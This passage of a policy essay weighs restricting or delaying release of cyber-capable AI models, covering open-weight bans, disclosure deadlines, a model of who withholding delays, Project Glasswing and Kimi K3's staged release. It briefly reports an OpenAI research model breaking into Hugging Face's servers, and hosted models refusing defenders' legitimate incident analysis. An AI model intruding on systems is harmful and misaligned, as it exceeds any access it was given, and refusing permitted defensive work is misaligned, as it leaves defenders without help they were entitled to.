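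According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had predicted that the administration would act less formally, by creating a vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. That could deter companies about as well as a commercial ban, but there would be no rule to challenge in court.

### Sovereignty, competition and displaced use

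*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology without another's permission. For governments outside the United States and China, open weights are one of the few ways to get a strong model that no foreign official can switch off. The June directive demonstrated this danger by taking two Anthropic models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. Mozilla gives more modest examples. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava with a model that works on a phone without a signal.

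Most of these projects use small models that nobody proposes to ban, so a rule aimed at the few most capable models would not affect them. It would matter more to a government that wanted to run a model like Kimi for its own ministries. If the data centres it used belonged to American cloud companies, an American rule on those companies could still affect it.

One objection to a ban is that it would protect a few rich companies from competition. Mozilla found that on 1 September the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a common index, at 60% of the price. Without open models, customers would have less to bargain with. Stout adds that cheap local models may be the only affordable way to put phishing detection and similar defences on billions of devices, and that DARPA published the systems from its AI security competition partly for this reason. Ball answers that free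 models discourage the investment that produces better ones. Stout replies that Linux copied much of what Windows did and investment moved elsewhere in the industry. Neither has much direct evidence about AI, though the companies buying Nvidia's chips do not seem to have lacked money this year.

Restricting one model also sends its users to others. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test on exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. An attacker who wanted the extra capability could use DeepSeek's model instead.

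The same thing would happen if American hosts had to stop offering Kimi. Law-abiding customers could move to Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. An attacker could move to a foreign host, perhaps Moonshot's own service, and the American company that might have noticed the requests would no longer see them.

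## What a delay is worth

People who find a security flaw in software often tell its maker first and the public later, a long-standing practice meant to give the maker time to act.

### Deadlines for vendors

People who find a software flaw tend to give the vendor a fixed period to patch it before they publish. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw before anyone had a patch, but with no deadline the vendor would have little reason to hurry, and somebody else might find the flaw in the meantime. Under the usual convention, as described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder publishes 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

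*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) works out how long to wait before disclosing a vulnerability. In its model, a public body sets the disclosure date, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, but users bear most of the losses from attacks, so a vendor left to itself usually patches later than would be best for society as a whole.

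Suppose that finishing a patch a week earlier would cost the vendor $100,000 and save users $300,000. If the vendor bears a fifth of its users' losses, hurrying would save it only $60,000, so it waits. If the flaw then becomes public and users' losses rise to $1 million a week, the vendor's share rises to $200,000, which is more than the cost of finishing a week earlier, so it hurries.

The best period before disclosure is therefore shorter than the vendor would choose, and sometimes the patch comes out on the day of disclosure. A longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the best period is even shorter. This reasoning doesn't give one number of days for every case, and the 90-day convention is a rule of thumb.

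Delaying a model's release is harder to plan than delaying the disclosure of a software flaw. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the one company that can fix the flaw, whereas a model that finds flaws creates work for thousands of companies and volunteers at once. The developer also can't decide when the delay ends, because a rival may publish a comparable model first.

### The adaptation buffer

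In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes treating the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". By this she means the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy is trying to control. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few enormous computing clusters. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so a government that wants to keep one dangerous skill away from terrorists has to watch more people and machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large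 plot of land a suspect.

A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made the related argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as more developers appear. They called for more effort to reduce the harm from whatever spread does occur.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean the buffer for that ability had already begun.

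The preparations do not have to involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She describes these as a non-specialist's sketch.

Many of them would take years. Toner wrote that a capability that first needed a world-class cluster often needed only a gaming chip a couple of years later, but open-weight models of any size now trail closed ones by months. A few months is long enough to update a browser, but probably not to replace a water company's control systems. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already released much better at hacking. She still prefers a short delay to permanent restriction, and suspects that many advocates of "nonproliferation" also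 really want a delay of a year or two.

### Who gains from a release

Whether a delay helps depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. A laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups want to use it. If the laboratory withholds the AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. Defenders can too, often with less money. Opportunists are attackers who would use the AI model if it were easy to get but have little means of finding another.

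A substitute might come from theft, distillation, a rival's release or the group's own research. Each route has a yearly rate, and the rates add up to a total, which Commey writes as λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. For example, an adversary with rates of 0.50 for a rival's release, 0.25 for distillation and 0.20 for theft would have a total rate of 0.95. The average wait is one divided by the total rate, so this adversary would wait about 1.05 years, and a defender with a total rate of 0.70 would wait about 1.43 years.

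The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). If the laboratory had released the model at the start, the group would certainly have it. If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, release therefore adds *q* · exp(−λ*t*) to the capability the group can expect to have at time *t*, and the group would probably have got the rest of *q* from a substitute anyway.

| Time after release | Added for sophisticated adversaries (λS = 0.95) | Added for defenders (λD = 0.70) | Added for opportunists (λ near 0) |
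|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79*q* | 0.84*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | Nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | Nearly *q* |

With these rates, release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries at every date. But Commey assumed the rates to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured them. Different rates can reverse the result. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after a year.

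The table also assumes the model is equally useful to everyone. Commey's baseline gives *q* as 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, the one-year additions are about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, and most of the defenders' advantage disappears.

### The chance that defenders finish first

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders before anyone else. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they succeed is

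μ / (μ + λS) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)].

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the head start ends. With μ = 2, λS = 0.95 and a six-month head start, the fraction is 0.68 and the bracket is 0.77, so the chance that defenders win before the head start ends is about 0.52. Commey's baseline value of 2.5 for μ, which is also assumed, would raise that chance to 0.60.

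| Defenders' average time to finish | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 35% | 52% | 64% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Speeding up the defenders helps far more than extending the head start. Defenders who need two years on average have only about a one-in-four chance of succeeding even with a one-year head start, while those who need a month on average usually succeed within three months.

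Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving defenders a head start before releasing the weights, releasing them immediately with safeguards, and releasing them immediately with almost no safeguards. With the baseline numbers, a head start of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since the calculation allowed at most two years. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start in 31%, hosted access in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and the share for hosted access ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions.

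The model leaves out events, such as open-weight releases, that give several groups a substitute at once. Anyone, including opportunists, can download GLM-5.3 on the day it appears. If rivals publish comparable weights at a rate of 0.50 a year, opportunists' rate of getting a substitute is no longer near zero, and withholding one AI model for a year deprives them of about 0.61*q* instead of nearly all of *q*.

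It also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, though a somewhat weaker model may be good enough for some attacks. It assumes that the selected defenders never leak the model, that their fixes always work, and that groups can't learn from one another. The baseline leaves out the time and hardware needed to use downloaded weights, but Commey tests fixed delays to address this. Immediate release, which gives both sides the weights on the same day, beats a head start only if defenders learn to use them sooner than adversaries do.

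### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the largest example of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could search important software for flaws. It then widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
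| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| August | More defenders, partly through security companies | Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Vetted security teams, in three tiers | Several models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |

The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also forecast that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

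The head start has no exact end date. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build complete exploits, came out about four months after the project began. It probably wasn't as capable as Mythos Preview, since its score on Epoch AI's cyber index was level with those of closed models from early in the year. Defenders may have kept part of their advantage after GLM-5.3 came out.

The partners found flaws much faster than they could fix them. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the patches.

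Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. By autumn, flaws reported in the spring were well past 90 days, but Anthropic was recording few new fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, and the number listed as fixed rose from 202 to 217.

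Dividing 217 by 37,966 would make the project look worse than it was, because many findings had not yet been checked and Anthropic updates the record only occasionally. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, found 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number of listed fixes. Those figures also leave out most of what the partners did with their own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, but doesn't say how many were fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a response to the May report, Schneier complained that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

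Companies that could fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to not having to go through volunteers. In terms of Commey's model, μ was high for a company with its own engineers and low for an unpaid maintainer, even though Anthropic was helping both.

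The growing number of duplicate reports is another sign that time to fix the flaws was running out. The record listed two duplicates in early September and 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to flaws going unfixed until someone else found them too. Those people reported the flaws, which an attacker would not have done.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck treats this as a reason to doubt that the discoveries were very dangerous. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers may also have had easier ways in, and the count isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

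The US government has tried to organise the repair work. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks flaws found with AI and passes them on to government and infrastructure defenders. According to Commey, the White House said in the announcement that this work had begun but gave no figures for repairs.

### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in stages, but for different reasons. It opened the hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by the 27th. The company explained on its Kimi blog that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to make the rollout reliable. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. The weights came out on the promised date,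 according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026).

During those eleven days, anyone could buy access to the hosted model, including attackers, although Moonshot could watch what they asked and ban them. No public record shows that anybody fixed a flaw because of the delay. Even if Moonshot had reserved the eleven days for a chosen group of defenders, they would have had only about a 6% chance of finishing first, by Commey's formula with μ = 2. The delay did give hosting companies time to get the model running.

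The delay before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out was about as short, at twelve days. OpenAI took much longer with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions until it released the full model 264 days after announcing it. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were all available to download the day they were announced.

Most people still had to wait for a usable Kimi K3 after the weights became available to download. Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators to run it, although a smaller setup can work. A criminal group with money could rent the hardware straight away, while a small hospital would more likely have to wait for a hosting company to offer the model. So even a staged release that ends on the same day for everyone can favour the side with more resources.

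### Which defenders have to wait

Critics of restriction argue that it delays weak defenders most. A state agency can steal a model or build its own, but a small software project can do neither. If the agency already has a substitute, withholding the model does not slow the agency but leaves the project less able to protect itself.

Hosted models may refuse to help even defenders who can pay for them. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an OpenAI research model that had broken into the company's servers. They first tried hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Without open weights, the investigation would probably have taken longer. Hugging Face still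 recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a vetted model of their own ready as a fallback.

Anthropic is trying to solve the same problem with tiers of access, without publishing weights. The Hacker News describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The model's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for defenders in the lowest tier and none for approved penetration testers. The lowest tier is meant for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, so blocking attack tasks there may be deliberate. But the boundary between defence and attack is hard to draw, as Hugging Face's staff discovered, and an organisation has to apply before it can use any tier, which is hard to do in an emergency.

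The reply to the critics is that restriction also delays opportunists, perhaps more than any other group. By Commey's figures, after a year release has added 0.50*q* for defenders and 0.39*q* for sophisticated adversaries, a net gain of 0.11*q* for defenders, while opportunists have gained nearly *q*. Suppose that a given amount of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands. Release then does more harm than good if opportunists do more than about 11% as much harm with the same capability as sophisticated adversaries do. If opportunists could have found an open substitute at a rate of 0.50 a year, the break-even point rises to about 18%.

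Neither percentage includes the other benefits of open weights, such as privacy and competition, or the harm from being unable to recall a model that turns out to be worse than expected. Nobody knows how much harm opportunists would do. Many would lack the skill or patience to complete an attack, but there are more of them, and better models carry out more of the attack for them.

Safeguards on open weights could in principle stop opportunists while leaving defenders with a useful model. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. That figure is probably too high for a popular model, because an opportunist can download a version without refusals once someone else has uploaded one.

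Glasswing suggests that most open-source maintainers lacked the capacity to handle reports rather than access to the model, though the critics are right that access matters. Anthropic ran the model for them and sent them the results, and they still couldn't keep up. Publishing the weights earlier would have let more people look for flaws, which would have brought the same maintainers more reports. Anthropic later let projects opt in to a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, received 34 reports from it. They rejected 19, rated six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

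Choosing the right recipients can make up for some of this. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. A few large vendors can protect many customers who don't have access to the model, as long as those customers install the updates. This still leaves gaps in software that no large vendor maintains.

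Commey recommends tying a head start to results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, rather than to a date. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether defenders have had long enough, because it earns money from a restricted model whether or not defenders fix anything. A developer that publishes its weights has the opposite incentive, since it gains users while misuse harms other people.

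Money for repairs would probably do more than a few extra weeks of delay. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August to help open-source developers fix flaws. The fund provides Claude credits, which a maintainer can use to have the model write a patch, but the maintainer still has to find time to check it.
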